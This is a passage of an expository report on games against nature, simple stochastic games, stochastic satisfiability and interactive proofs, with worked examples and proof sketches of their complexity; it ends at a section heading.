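# Games against nature and simple stochastic games: what a random player does to a game's complexity and to a debate

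## Games, chance moves and measures of difficulty

Games against nature and simple stochastic games are two models from computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. In both models, some moves belong to a random player, which chooses them with known probabilities and has no goal. The older literature calls this player nature. In Christos Papadimitriou's games against nature, from the 1980s, one strategic player faces only chance. Anne Condon's simple stochastic games, from 1992, are played on a graph and have two strategic opponents as well as chance. Since 2018, a related kind of game has served as a model of AI debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge.

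In most of these games, a claimant argues that a statement is true, a refuter argues that it is false, and a judge with limited computing power declares the winner by fixed rules.

### The value of a position

Take a game in which both players see everything and every play ends in a win or a loss for the claimant. A strategy is a rule for picking the next move from the history of play so far. If play must stop after a bounded number of moves, anyone with enough time can work out who ought to win by starting at the end. A final position has value 1 if the claimant has won and 0 otherwise. Every earlier position takes its value from the positions that one move can reach:

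- the largest of their values, if the claimant is to move;
- the smallest, if the refuter is to move;
- their average, weighted by the chance of each move, if the random player is to move.

The resulting number for the starting position is the value of the game, which is the probability that the claimant wins when every strategic player plays optimally.

A tree three moves deep is enough to show how much depends on the rule. The claimant opens with Left or Right, a second player picks one of three replies, and a fair coin toss decides the last move. After Left, every reply leads to a toss between a win and a loss, so each has value 1/2. After Right, the toss doesn't affect the result, and two replies lead to a win (value 1) while the third leads to a loss (value 0).

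| Second player | Value of Left | Value of Right | Best opening | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally of the claimant (maximum) | 1/2 | 1 | Right | 1 |
| Refuter (minimum) | 1/2 | 0 | Left | 1/2 |
| Random player (average) | 1/2 | 2/3 | Right | 2/3 |

Replacing the refuter with a random player raises the value from 1/2 to 2/3 and changes the correct opening. A claimant who has prepared for random play and opens with Right loses every time to a competent refuter. The two opponents are interchangeable only where the claimant can be certain of winning. If the random player gives every legal move some chance, the claimant has a sure win against random play exactly when there is a sure win against the refuter, because an average of winning probabilities equals 1 only if all of them do.

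### Time, memory and certificates

This tree has twelve endings. A game of fifty moves with two options at each has 2⁵⁰ endings, or about 10¹⁵, and working backwards through all of them is slow. Complexity theory provides terms for describing how slow this is and whether a better method could avoid working through every ending.

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time, meaning that its worst-case running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Testing whether a number is prime is one such problem, though three computer scientists at the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur proved this only in 2002, according to MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021).

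NP contains the problems whose yes answers have short certificates that a computer can check in polynomial time. In the travelling salesman problem, the question is whether some round trip through a list of places stays within a given distance limit, and any trip that does is a certificate. coNP contains the problems whose no answers have such certificates. "Does every round trip exceed the limit?" is in coNP because a single trip within the limit proves that the answer is no. Nobody knows a similarly short certificate for a yes. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes an example from Sweden. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 24,978 places that was 855,597 units long, which anyone with the data could check. Proving that no shorter tour existed took researchers until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer.

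Problems in NP ∩ coNP have short certificates for both yes and no answers. Primality testing is an example. A factor certifies that a number is composite, and mathematicians have known since the mid-1970s how to certify that a number is prime. A polynomial-time algorithm followed in 2002, but membership in both classes does not guarantee one.

Complexity theorists compare problems using reductions, which are polynomial-time translations of one problem into another that preserve the answer. Suppose the question is whether some k of the n points in a graph touch every line. A set of points touches every line exactly when no line joins two of the points left out. The question is therefore equivalent to whether there are n − k points with no line between any two of them, and an algorithm for the second problem solves the first. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and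 every other problem in the class reduces to it. The travelling salesman problem is complete for NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the input length, however long it takes. It contains NP, because a machine can try the possible certificates one after another and reuse the same memory. PSPACE is itself contained in exponential time, because a machine with polynomial memory has only exponentially many states (Melder 2021, *CMSC 858M*). *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum 1998) describes a game called generalized geography, which gives a PSPACE-complete problem. Two players take turns pushing a marker along the arrows of a graph, no arrow may be used twice, and the first player who cannot move loses. The problem is to decide whether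 a given player can force a win.

Complexity theorists widely believe that PSPACE is larger than P, but nobody has proved it. A proof would have to show that some problem solvable in linear memory can't be solved in time n^k for any constant k. For decades, the best known lower bounds for such problems on general machines were about n log n. Williams (2025) showed in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* that any t-step computation on a multitape Turing machine, a standard formal model of a computer, can run in memory of order √(t log t). This implies that some linear-memory problems take nearly n² steps. Reducing the memory to t^ε for every ε > 0 would prove P ≠ PSPACE, but that would be a much stronger result than the square-root bound.

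Beliefs of this sort can be wrong even when a field relies on them. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow every algorithm for a certain NP-complete problem must be, on which hundreds of studies build. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* reported that Williams and the hypothesis's two originators were helping to organise an independent review. In November the same companies published proofs of an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* explains that this result would not by itself prove P ≠ NP. Whether P equals PSPACE also remains open.

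### Formulas as games

The standard PSPACE-complete problem is itself a game. A Boolean formula combines true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". In a quantified Boolean formula, a prefix introduces each variable in turn with "there exists" (∃) or "for all" (∀), for example:

∃x ∀y ∃z: (x or y) and (y or z) and (not y or not z)

The claimant chooses the variables that follow ∃ and the refuter chooses those that follow ∀, in the order of the prefix. The claimant wins if the chosen values make the formula true. In the example, the claimant sets x to true and, after the refuter chooses y, sets z to the opposite of y. This makes all three brackets true for either value of y, so the claimant has a winning strategy. By definition, this means the quantified formula is true.

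The order of the prefix matters. If the claimant had to fix z before seeing y, the refuter could set y equal to z and make one of the last two brackets false. If a coin chose y instead of the refuter, the claimant would win half the time. Papadimitriou's stochastic satisfiability uses formulas with coin tosses in place of "for all".

A winning strategy is a poor certificate because it can be huge. It must include a reply to everything the refuter might do, and a refuter with 25 variables can set them in more than 33 million ways. Determining who wins takes much less memory than storing a strategy. A computer can follow one line of play to its end, note who won, back up one move, try the alternative and overwrite whatever it no longer needs. With 50 variables it works through up to about 10¹⁵ lines of play, but it stores only the current line and a few bits for each move, so the problem is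 in PSPACE.

It is also as hard as anything in PSPACE, because any computation with limited memory can be turned into such a game. Suppose a machine with limited memory runs for 2^k steps, and the claimant asserts that it gets from its initial state A to an accepting state B, where a state includes the full contents of memory. The judge has no time to replay the run, so the claimant names a state M as the halfway point, and the refuter chooses which half to dispute, A to M or M to B. They repeat this with the disputed half until, after k rounds, a single step is left for the judge to check. If the assertion is true, the claimant can win by naming the real midpoints. If it is false, at least one half is false whatever M the claimant names, so the refuter can win by picking a false half every time.

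In one kind of game, two opponents with unlimited computing power exchange polynomially many messages of polynomial length, and a polynomial-time judge reads the transcript and names the winner. Chandra and colleagues proved that such games can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE, a general result that Feigenbaum takes as her starting point. A machine with polynomial memory has at most exponentially many states, so polynomially many rounds suffice, and the whole exchange fits into a quantified Boolean formula of polynomial length.

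### Explicit and succinct games

A game is succinct if its input is a short set of rules from which a computer could generate the positions one by one. For example, a formula with fifty variables fits on a page but defines a game with a huge number of positions. In an explicit game, the input is the complete list of positions, usually given as a graph. Complexity theorists measure running time against the length of the input, so an algorithm that examines every position can take polynomial time on an explicit game but exponential time on a succinct one.

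Generalized geography shows that a small change of rules can change how hard a game is to solve. When each arrow can be used only once, a position on a graph with 20 points and 30 arrows consists of the marker's place and the set of arrows already used. There are 2³⁰ such sets, about a billion, though not all of them can arise in play. If players may reuse arrows and endless play counts as a draw, a position is just the marker's place and the player to move, which gives 40 possibilities. A computer can then solve the game in polynomial time by labelling the dead ends as lost for the player to move and working backwards from them.

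The chief difference between the two models is that Papadimitriou's games are succinct and Condon's are explicit, so a hardness result for the first does not carry over to the second. Gurvich and Miltersen (2008), in *On the computational complexity of solving stochastic mean-payoff games*, describe Condon's version as a game in which a pebble moves around a directed graph. Each vertex belongs to Player 1, Player 2 or chance, and its owner moves the pebble to the next vertex. Player 1 tries to bring the pebble to a special terminal vertex, and Player 2 tries to prevent that.

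If the graph had no loops, backward computation would solve the game with one maximum, minimum or average per position. With loops, there may be no last move to start from, and the values of positions can depend on one another. Both players have optimal positional strategies, which fix one move for each position regardless of how play got there, so it is enough to search among these. But a player who owns n positions with two arrows each still has 2ⁿ positional strategies to choose from.

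### Where chance moves came from

Game theorists had studied chance moves of this kind for decades before complexity theorists took them up. Shapley introduced his model in *Stochastic Games* (1953). In *Stochastic games* (2015), Solan and Vieille call it the first general dynamic model of a game. The game is always in one of finitely many states. At each stage both players choose an action at the same time, and the pair of actions determines a payment from one player to the other and the probabilities of the next state.

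Shapley also required some chance of stopping at every step, so that play ends with probability 1 and the expected total payment is finite. Every such game has a value, and both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game*. These strategies may involve randomising, since a player who chooses at the same time as the opponent often does best to be unpredictable.

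In 1957 Dean Gillette dropped the chance of stopping. Play then goes on forever and the payments can add up without limit, so Gillette scored a play by its long-run average payment per step. He argued that positional strategies without randomising are still optimal when the players move in turn and see everything. His proof contained an error, which Liggett and Lippman later repaired. In *Stochastic games have a value* (1982), Mertens and Neyman announced a proof that games with simultaneous moves also have a value under the average payment, which had been an open question. Condon's games are a special case of Gillette's in which the only payment comes at the terminal point, so positional strategies are optimal in them too.

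### From an opponent to a coin

Shapley and Gillette used chance to move the game from state to state while two opponents competed over the payments. The rest of this subject concerns what changes when a player who moves at random replaces an opponent who tries to win.

Replacing an optimal opponent with a random player never lowers the claimant's chance of winning, because the average over the opponent's moves is never smaller than the minimum. However, it does not make succinct games easier for a computer to analyse. Feigenbaum summarises Papadimitriou's main result by saying that playing against nature is "just as hard" as playing against an evenly matched opponent.

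How hard a game's value is to compute is a separate question from how much a judge can learn by watching one play. In a midpoint game with fifty rounds, a refuter who looks for the false half each time always beats a claimant who lies. A random refuter chooses a half by chance. If the claimant keeps one half true in every round, the random refuter picks the false one with probability 1/2 each time and exposes the lie with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, less than one in 10¹⁵. The value of the game is therefore 1 when the claimant's statement is true and 1 − 2⁻⁵⁰ when it is false. A computer can still tell the two cases apart by calculating the value exactly, but a judge who watches one play will almost certainly see the claimant win in either case. Complexity theorists call the difference between the two winning probabilities a gap; this report calls it the margin. From 1985 onwards, much of the work on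 random opponents went into designing games with a wider margin.

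## Papadimitriou's games against nature, 1983–1985

Papadimitriou came to random opponents through optimisation. A farmer may have to sow before knowing the weather, and a firm may have to order stock before knowing demand, but nobody sets the weather or demand to make their plans fail. In a 1983 conference paper, Papadimitriou modelled such decisions as games against a "disinterested opponent" who moves at random, and showed that several natural problems of this kind are PSPACE-complete. The journal version, *Games against nature*, appeared in 1985.

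Decision theorists were already using the phrase "games against nature". In *Games Against Nature*, Milnor (1951) used axioms to study which criterion a player should follow when the probabilities of nature's moves are unknown. In Papadimitriou's games, the rules specify these probabilities and the claimant tries to maximise the probability of winning, so there is no criterion to choose. The only difficulty is computing whether the maximum probability is high enough.

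In Feigenbaum's statement of the general model, a random player replaces the previous section's refuter and writes each of its messages by tossing fair coins. An optimal claimant must win with probability at least 1/2 if the statement is true and less than 1/2 if it is false. Papadimitriou proved that these games can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, the same class that games between two strategic opponents can decide.

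### Stochastic satisfiability

The theorem is easiest to prove for a game on formulas. Stochastic satisfiability, or SSAT, takes a Boolean formula whose prefix contains "there exists" (∃) and a random quantifier, written R here. The claimant sets each variable that follows ∃, and a fair coin sets each variable that follows R, in the order of the prefix. The question is whether an optimal claimant makes the formula true with probability at least 1/2. Here is an example with two coins:

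∃x Ry ∃z Rw: (x or y) and (not x or z or w) and (not y or not z)

Suppose the claimant sets x to true. If y comes up false, the claimant sets z to true and all three brackets hold. If y comes up true, the claimant must set z to false to satisfy the third bracket. The second bracket then depends on w, so the claimant wins half the time. Averaged over the two values of y, the chance of winning is 3/4. If the claimant sets x to false instead, the first bracket fails whenever y is false, so the claimant wins at most half the time. The value of the formula is therefore 3/4, and the claimant should open by setting x to true.

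If a refuter chose y and w instead of the two coins, the refuter would win this game. After x = true, the refuter sets y to true. The claimant then needs w to be true, and the refuter sets it to false. After x = false, the refuter wins at once by setting y to false. The example is therefore false as a quantified Boolean formula.

A computer can translate any game of the general kind into such a formula. The bits of the players' messages become variables. The judge's computation, which takes polynomially many steps, becomes a list of short clauses over extra variables that record the machine's state after each step. These extra variables go at the end of the prefix, under ∃. The claimant gains nothing by choosing them, because only one setting is consistent with the transcript and the machine's rules.

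Feigenbaum sets the threshold at a probability of at least 1/2, while Melder, and Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues in *Random Debaters and the Hardness of Approximating Stochastic Functions*, require more than 1/2. The theorem holds either way. With k coins every value is a multiple of 2^−k, so "more than 1/2" means "at least 1/2 + 2^−k", and the hardness proof below produces no game whose value is exactly 1/2.

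Asking whether the value is above 0 is the same as asking whether any setting of the variables satisfies the formula, since the coins have some chance of falling the right way. That problem is only NP-complete. Asking whether the value equals 1 is the same as asking whether the claimant could beat a refuter, so it is PSPACE-complete without further argument. The problem stays this hard at 1/2, but that requires a proof, since the claimant can lose a great many lines of play and still meet the threshold.

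*Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles* (2018), a survey, classifies Papadimitriou's games under hidden information, although the claimant sees every move made so far and is ignorant only of future tosses. The two situations are closely related, because a card shuffled into place before the game and turned over in round ten has the same probabilities as a card drawn at random in round ten. A coin that the claimant will see late, or never, goes late in the formula's prefix. This works because nobody chose the hidden card with the claimant's strategy in mind.

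### Why polynomial memory is enough

SSAT is in PSPACE because a computer can evaluate the tree of plays depth first, as it would for a quantified Boolean formula. It keeps the larger value at each of the claimant's variables and the average at each coin. Averaging produces fractions, so the proof must also bound their length, since a fraction with exponentially many digits would not fit in polynomial memory.

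The fractions take little memory to store. The value at the end of a play is 0 or 1, and at each coin flip the computer averages the values of the two outcomes. A position with c coin flips still to come therefore has value a/2^c, where a is a whole number between 0 and 2^c, so c + 1 bits are enough to store a. The computer keeps at most one such fraction for each level of the tree. For a formula with 50 variables, that is at most 50 × 51 = 2,550 bits, or about 320 bytes, plus the formula and the current setting of the variables.

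Biased coins change little. If each probability's denominator fits in b bits, the product of c such denominators fits in bc bits, which is still polynomial. Littman (1999) notes in *Initial Experiments in Stochastic Satisfiability* that allowing arbitrary rational probabilities does not change any of the complexity results.

### Why the problem is as hard as anything in PSPACE

The other half of the theorem only requires reducing quantified Boolean formulas to SSAT. The reduction takes a quantified formula in which the refuter sets k variables and replaces every "for all" with a coin flip.

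If the formula is true, the claimant has a strategy that wins no matter what the refuter does. The same strategy wins against every sequence of tosses, so the value of the new game is 1.

If the formula is false, the refuter has a winning strategy. Against any fixed strategy for the claimant, the refuter's winning choices form one particular sequence of k bits, and the coins produce exactly this sequence with probability 2^−k. The claimant therefore loses with probability at least 2^−k under any strategy, so the value is at most 1 − 2^−k. The earlier example, a false quantified formula with two coins, reaches this bound with a value of 3/4 = 1 − 2^−2.

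So far the threshold of 1/2 is no help, because 1 and 1 − 2^−k both lie at or above it. The remedy is to pull both numbers down so that they fall on opposite sides of 1/2. Add one more coin at the start. If it comes up heads, the players play the game just described. If it comes up tails, they play a side lottery, which the claimant wins with probability 2^−(k+1), for instance by tossing k + 1 further coins and getting heads every time. The value of the combined game is the average of the two parts:

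- for a true formula, (1 + 2^−(k+1))/2 = 1/2 + 2^−(k+2);
- for a false formula, at most (1 − 2^−k + 2^−(k+1))/2 = 1/2 − 2^−(k+2).

Without the lottery, a true formula would give a probability of exactly 1/2 and a false one a probability just below it. That would work for a threshold of "at least 1/2" but not for "more than 1/2". Any lottery with a winning probability strictly between 0 and 2^−k would work for both thresholds, and 2^−(k+1) is the midpoint of that range.

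With k = 3, the winning probability before the extra coin is 1 for a true formula and at most 7/8 for a false one. The player wins the lottery with probability 1/16. The overall winning probability is therefore (1 + 1/16)/2 = 17/32, or 0.53125, for a true formula and at most (7/8 + 1/16)/2 = 15/32, or 0.46875, for a false one.

The combined game must itself be an SSAT formula. Let a be the new coin and b₁ to b_(k+1) the coins of the lottery. The combined formula consists of the original clauses, each with "or not a" added, and the new clauses (a or b₁), (a or b₂) and so on up to (a or b_(k+1)). When a is true, the new clauses hold automatically and the original formula decides the game. When a is false, the extended original clauses hold automatically and the claimant wins only if every b is true.

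Some versions of SSAT allow at most three entries per clause, and adding "or not a" may produce four. A clause (p or q or r or s) can then become the pair (p or q or u) and (not u or r or s), where u is a new variable that the claimant sets at the end. If the version requires ∃ and R to alternate strictly, unused variables can fill the gaps in the prefix. The translation adds variables and clauses in proportion to the length of the original formula, so it runs in polynomial time and SSAT is PSPACE-complete.

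### An exponentially small margin

The two cases in this proof differ by 2^−(k+1), so the margin halves with every coin. A tighter bound would still shrink at this rate, as the formula "for all y₁ to y_k: y₁ or y₂ or … or y_k" shows. The claimant has no moves in this formula. It is false because the refuter can set every variable to false, but the coins do so with probability only 2^−k.

As in the midpoint game, exact evaluation distinguishes a true formula from a false one, but watching a single play provides little evidence. Suppose k = 3, an observer considers a true and a false formula equally likely, and the claimant's chance of winning on the false formula is at its upper bound. Seeing the claimant win once should then raise the observer's probability of "true" from 50% to at most 53.125%.

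Over N independent plays, the observed share of wins typically differs from the true probability by about 1/(2√N), so detecting a difference of 2^−(k+2) from 1/2 takes a number of plays proportional to 4^k. The table assumes that the probability of winning on a false formula is at its upper bound, and it allows a 5% chance of error. Its last column covers the game before the extra coin and the lottery are added. In that game a true formula never leads to a loss, so a single loss proves the formula false.

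| Coins k | Distance from 1/2 | Plays needed near 1/2 | Plays needed to see a loss in the original game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03125 | about 700 | 23 |
| 10 | 0.00024 | about 11 million | about 3,070 |
| 20 | 0.00000024 | about 1.2 × 10¹³ | about 3.1 million |
| 50 | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | about 1.4 × 10³¹ | about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ |

Moving the two cases to either side of 1/2 makes them harder to distinguish by sampling, raising the number of plays needed from the order of 2^k to the order of 4^k. Both figures assume that the claimant plays perfectly, and they leave out the computation needed to find the perfect moves, which is a PSPACE-hard task in general.

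Even polynomially many plays therefore give a judge almost no evidence about the statement once k is large. Games with a wide margin required different methods, which complexity theorists found between 1985 and 1990.

The reduction leaves open whether the value is hard to estimate. With k = 20, an algorithm that always answered "0.5" would be wrong by only 0.00000024 for a true formula, and by the same amount for a false formula whose value is at its bound. Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor proved in the 1990s that closely approximating these problems is also PSPACE-hard, but they needed more than Papadimitriou's theorem.

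### Dynamic graph reliability

Papadimitriou used SSAT to prove results about problems that people outside logic might care about, such as dynamic graph reliability. In this problem, a traveller wants to get from a point s to a point t in a network of one-way links, and links fail along the way. For every point x and every link e, the input gives the probability that e fails before the next move if the traveller is at x. Failed links don't recover. The question is whether the traveller has a strategy that reaches t with probability at least 1/2.

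In the older problem of plain graph reliability, each link has one chance to fail, with a given probability, and the task is to compute the probability that an intact route from s to t remains. The traveller makes no decisions. Leslie Valiant had shown that this problem is complete for #P, a class of problems that involve counting solutions rather than deciding whether one exists. In the dynamic version, links keep failing during the journey, and the traveller's position affects which ones are at risk.

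A small example shows the difference. Suppose s has links to a and b, each of which has one link to t. While the traveller waits at s, the links from a to t and from b to t each fail with probability 1/2, independently. No more links can fail once the traveller moves to b, but if the traveller moves to a and the link from a to t still works, it fails with probability 0.4 before the traveller can use it.

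The best strategy is to go by way of b whenever its link is intact. This happens half the time, and the traveller then reaches t for certain. In another quarter of cases only a's link is intact, and going by way of a succeeds with probability 0.6. The total is 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.65, so the answer is yes. A traveller who preferred a whenever its link was intact would succeed with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.55. One who had to choose the route before seeing any failures could do no better than 0.5.

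The input lists the whole network, but the game is still succinct, as in generalized geography, because a position includes the set of failed links. Polynomial memory is enough to solve it, however. The traveller may benefit from turning back after finding a broken link, but gains nothing by returning to a point unless another link has failed since the last visit. At most m links can fail in a network with n points and m links, so the traveller never needs more than n(m + 1) moves. A depth-first search can therefore try the possible failures one at a time and reuse its memory, as it does for formulas.

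Condon and colleagues give a reduction in which a road network imitates a formula. Its first part is a chain of forks, one for each variable. At the fork for x, the traveller passes through a point labelled "x" or one labelled "not x". Visiting "x" always destroys every later link labelled "not x", and vice versa. The route so far therefore records the settings of the variables, although the traveller carries no memory of them.

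The traveller can go either way at a fork for one of the claimant's variables. At a fork for a coin, the link to "x" fails with probability 1/2 as the traveller arrives, and a failure forces the route through "not x". If the link survives, the traveller could still override the coin by going through "not x". Condon and colleagues therefore use formulas in which coin variables never appear negated, so the traveller gains nothing by making one false. They prove separately that such formulas remain hard.

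The second part of the network tests the clauses. If there are m clauses, there are m test tracks, and when the traveller reaches the junction in front of them, the entrance to each fails with probability 1 − 1/m. On average one entrance survives. For large m there are three cases:

- with probability about 1/e, or 0.37, no entrance survives and the traveller is stuck;
- with probability about 0.37, exactly one survives, and the traveller gets through only if the clause on that track has a link labelled with a true variable or true negation;
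- with the remaining probability of about 0.26, at least two survive, and a detour between tracks leads to t whatever the clauses contain.

The probability of reaching t is thus about 0.26 + 0.37f, where f is the expected share of clauses that the traveller's choices satisfy. It is 0.63 if every clause holds and about 0.60 if nine in ten do. Computing the best probability exactly is PSPACE-hard, because it gives the best expected share of satisfied clauses, which is itself PSPACE-hard to compute. A trick like the side lottery can move the cut-off to 1/2. A risky link in front of the whole network lowers all the probabilities in proportion, and a risky shortcut from s to t raises them.

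Another of Papadimitriou's complete problems is the dynamic Markov process. A system moves at random among n states according to a table of probabilities. In each state the controller may make a decision, at a cost, that alters the table, and the question is whether some strategy gets the system from the first state to the last at an expected cost of at most B. Condon and colleagues define a decision's effect by the transition it governs, but if decisions influenced only the next transition, this would be an ordinary Markov decision process, which linear programming solves in time polynomial in n. The problem is presumably hard because the alterations last, which makes the current table part of the position, just as the set of failed links is part of the traveller's.

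*Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles* says that chance raises some problems from NP-complete to PSPACE-complete. For example, when a formula has only existential quantifiers, a satisfying assignment is a short certificate. But if coin flips come between the claimant's choices, the obvious certificate is a whole strategy, which can be exponentially long.

### Stochastic satisfiability in planning

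Researchers in artificial intelligence adopted SSAT in the late 1990s as a common language for planning under uncertainty. In the usual translation, the planner's actions become the claimant's variables, uncertain effects become coin flips, and the formula encodes how actions lead to outcomes and what counts as success. The order of the variables in the prefix determines what the planner will know when making each choice.

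Littman explains how different prefixes correspond to different planning problems and complexity classes. The formula from the beginning of this section has a different value under each prefix, even though its three brackets stay the same.

| Prefix | Value of the example | Name of the problem | Complete for | Planning problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∃x ∃y ∃z ∃w | 1 | SAT | NP | Find the likeliest single course of events that reaches the goal |
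| Rx Ry Rz Rw | 3/8 | MAJSAT | PP | Find how often a given plan succeeds |
| ∃x ∃z Ry Rw | 1/2 | E-MAJSAT | NP^PP | Find the best plan of limited size |
| ∃x Ry ∃z Rw | 3/4 | SSAT | PSPACE | Find the best plan over a limited number of steps |

PP is the class of problems like "do at least half of all settings satisfy this formula?". Here six of the sixteen settings do, a fraction of 3/8. NP^PP contains problems in which a computer could guess part of the answer and then check it with a PP computation. The last two rows show the value of information in this example. A planner who must fix x and z in advance succeeds half the time, and seeing y before choosing z raises that to three times in four.

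The same framework covers reasoning without actions. A belief network is a diagram of uncertain facts in which each fact's probability depends on a few others. Littman, Stephen Majercik and Toniann Pitassi showed how to turn a belief network into a formula with a variable for each fact and one for each entry in the network's probability tables. Deciding whether a fact's probability, given the evidence, meets a given threshold then becomes an instance of MAJSAT.

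Littman's solver extends the Davis–Putnam–Logemann–Loveland procedure, a standard search method for ordinary satisfiability. It computes maxima and averages along the prefix but skips branches that can't affect the answer. Suppose the question is whether the value is at least 0.8, and setting the next variable to false gives 0.85. If the variable belongs to the claimant, the search can stop there. If a coin sets the variable and the first branch gives 0.5, the search can also stop, because even a second branch worth 1 would bring the average only to 0.75. For most other results at a coin, the solver has to explore both branches.

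In the earlier example this saves half the work. If the solver tries x = false first, only y is left in the first bracket, so the solver sets y to true and, because y is a coin, halves the result. The third bracket then forces z to be false, which satisfies the formula and gives this branch a value of 1/2. That meets a threshold of 1/2, so the solver can answer yes without trying x = true, the better opening.

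To see how hard such problems are in practice, Littman generated 1,000 random formulas with 20 variables and up to 141 clauses, and measured the average work needed for different prefixes and thresholds. All four types were easy with few clauses, hardest at an intermediate number and easier again with many, as was already known for ordinary satisfiability. At their peaks, SAT was easiest, followed by E-MAJSAT, SSAT and finally MAJSAT. This order does not match that of their complexity classes, because MAJSAT's class is contained in those of E-MAJSAT and SSAT.

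This is probably because coins are harder to prune than choices, and every variable in MAJSAT is a coin. Replacing coins with choices made the average instance easier even where it made the problem formally harder. This is consistent with Papadimitriou's theorem, which concerns how the difficulty of the worst cases grows with formula size. Random formulas with 20 variables have only about a million settings each and may include few of those worst cases.

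Later work that cites Papadimitriou applies stochastic satisfiability (SSAT) to planning with contingencies, approximate planning, and the analysis of networked automation systems that combine random events with continuous physical processes. One variant, dependency SSAT, replaces the single order of the prefix with a separate list, for each choice, of the coins it may depend on. It can describe several agents who each see only part of what has happened, which a game with a single, fully informed claimant cannot represent.

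## Random challenges with a wide margin, 1985–1990

In 1985 László Babai proposed a game in which a single play gives a judge evidence about whether a statement is true. He named it after King Arthur, the random player, and the wizard Merlin, the claimant, whom Arthur does not trust. Babai and Moran (1988), who wrote up the theory, describe Arthur–Merlin games as games against nature with the added condition that the claimant's chance of winning must be above 2/3 if the statement is true and below 1/3 if it is false.

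Repetition quickly widens a margin of this size. The players play k boards at once, and the claimant must win more than half of them. Babai and Moran show that the wrong side wins with probability below 0.9428^k, so 235 boards bring the error under one in a million. With the tiny margin of Papadimitriou's 1985 proof, a formula with 50 coins would need about 10³¹ boards.

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff independently arrived at a similar game. In the journal version of their paper, *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989), the judge tosses coins in secret and sends the claimant only a question computed from them. The three researchers called this an interactive proof, and IP is the class of problems that have one. The judge can rely on the result without knowing anything about the claimant's methods, as long as the judge's own coins are fair.

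The best-known example is due to Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson. The claimant says that two graphs are different, meaning that no renumbering of the points turns one into the other. The judge secretly picks one of the graphs at random, randomly renumbers its points, and asks the claimant which graph it was. If the graphs differ, an all-powerful claimant can always tell. If they are the same, the renumbered graph contains no information about the judge's choice, so the claimant can only guess and is right half the time. The probability of answering twenty such questions correctly when the claim is false is below one in a million.

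Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved that public coins are enough for any interactive proof, with two more moves. This holds even for this game, which seems to depend on secrecy because a claimant who saw the coins would never give a wrong answer. For graphs, the textbook chapter *Interactive proofs* shows how the claimant can argue about the size of a set instead. Take two graphs on six points, neither of which has any symmetry. Each has 6! = 720 renumbered copies, so together they have 1,440 copies if they differ and only 720 if they are the same. The random player publicly picks a random hash function, which assigns every graph to one of 4,096 cells, and then a random cell. The claimant must produce a copy that falls in this cell. This is possible at most 17.6% of the time with 720 copies and at least 28.9% of the time with 1,440, and repeating the game widens the gap.

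### Why the condition looked severe

When the claimant has no moves and the judge only looks at coin tosses, games without a margin can decide PP-complete problems, including MAJSAT from the previous section. Requiring a margin limits these games to the problems in BPP, which a computer can solve quickly by tossing coins and accepting a small chance of error. Many theorists suspect that BPP is no larger than P.

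Neither coin flips nor conversation adds much power on its own. If the judge's questions are not random, a transcript that ends in acceptance is a certificate that anyone can check, so the game can decide only problems in NP.

The restriction also seemed to make long games pointless. When the claimant faces a refuter who plays to win, a game with a fixed number of moves corresponds to a quantified formula with that many alternating blocks of "there exists" and "for all". Such games decide the problems in the polynomial hierarchy. A single move by the claimant gives NP, a single move by the refuter gives coNP, and theorists generally believe that each further move adds new problems. Babai proved that in Arthur–Merlin games any fixed number of moves can be cut to two, a random question and one answer, so longer games of fixed length decide no new problems. The resulting class, AM, lies within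 the second level of the hierarchy.

The proof moves the random player's turn ahead of the claimant's. Suppose the claimant chooses among 1,024 openings before the coins are tossed, and on a false statement each opening wins with probability at most 1/10. If the coins were tossed first, a dishonest claimant could look for an opening that wins with those particular coins. The new game therefore uses 40 boards with separate coin tosses, and the claimant must play the same opening on all of them. Any given opening wins at least half the boards with probability below 1.4 × 10⁻⁹, so even a claimant who searches all 1,024 openings after seeing the coins finds one that does so with probability below one in 700,000. This works only because 1/10 is well below 1/2. If each opening won with probability 1/2 − 2⁻⁵⁰, no practical number of boards would be enough.

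Babai and Moran extended the argument to halve the number of moves in longer games. After each switch, the random player picks one board to continue on, since otherwise the number of boards would grow exponentially. The game still grows with every halving, so the method can reduce the number of moves by any constant factor but cannot reduce a polynomial number of moves to two.

Ravi Boppana, Johan Håstad and Stathis Zachos gave a reason to think that AM does not even contain coNP. If it did, then for a second-level problem of the form "is there a y such that every z passes this test?", the claimant could name y and then play a two-move game to show that every z passes. This three-move game can be shortened to two moves, so the problem would be in AM. The entire polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to its second level, which few theorists believe happens.

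This left games whose number of rounds grows with the input. For these, Lance Fortnow and Sipser constructed an oracle, an imaginary black box that answers certain questions in one step. They showed that when every machine can consult it, games with polynomially many rounds cannot decide every problem in coNP. The result doesn't settle what happens without the oracle, but it rules out proving that these games can decide all of coNP by an argument that works with every oracle. According to *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992), theorists generally believed that IP was not much larger than NP.

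### A month of e-mail

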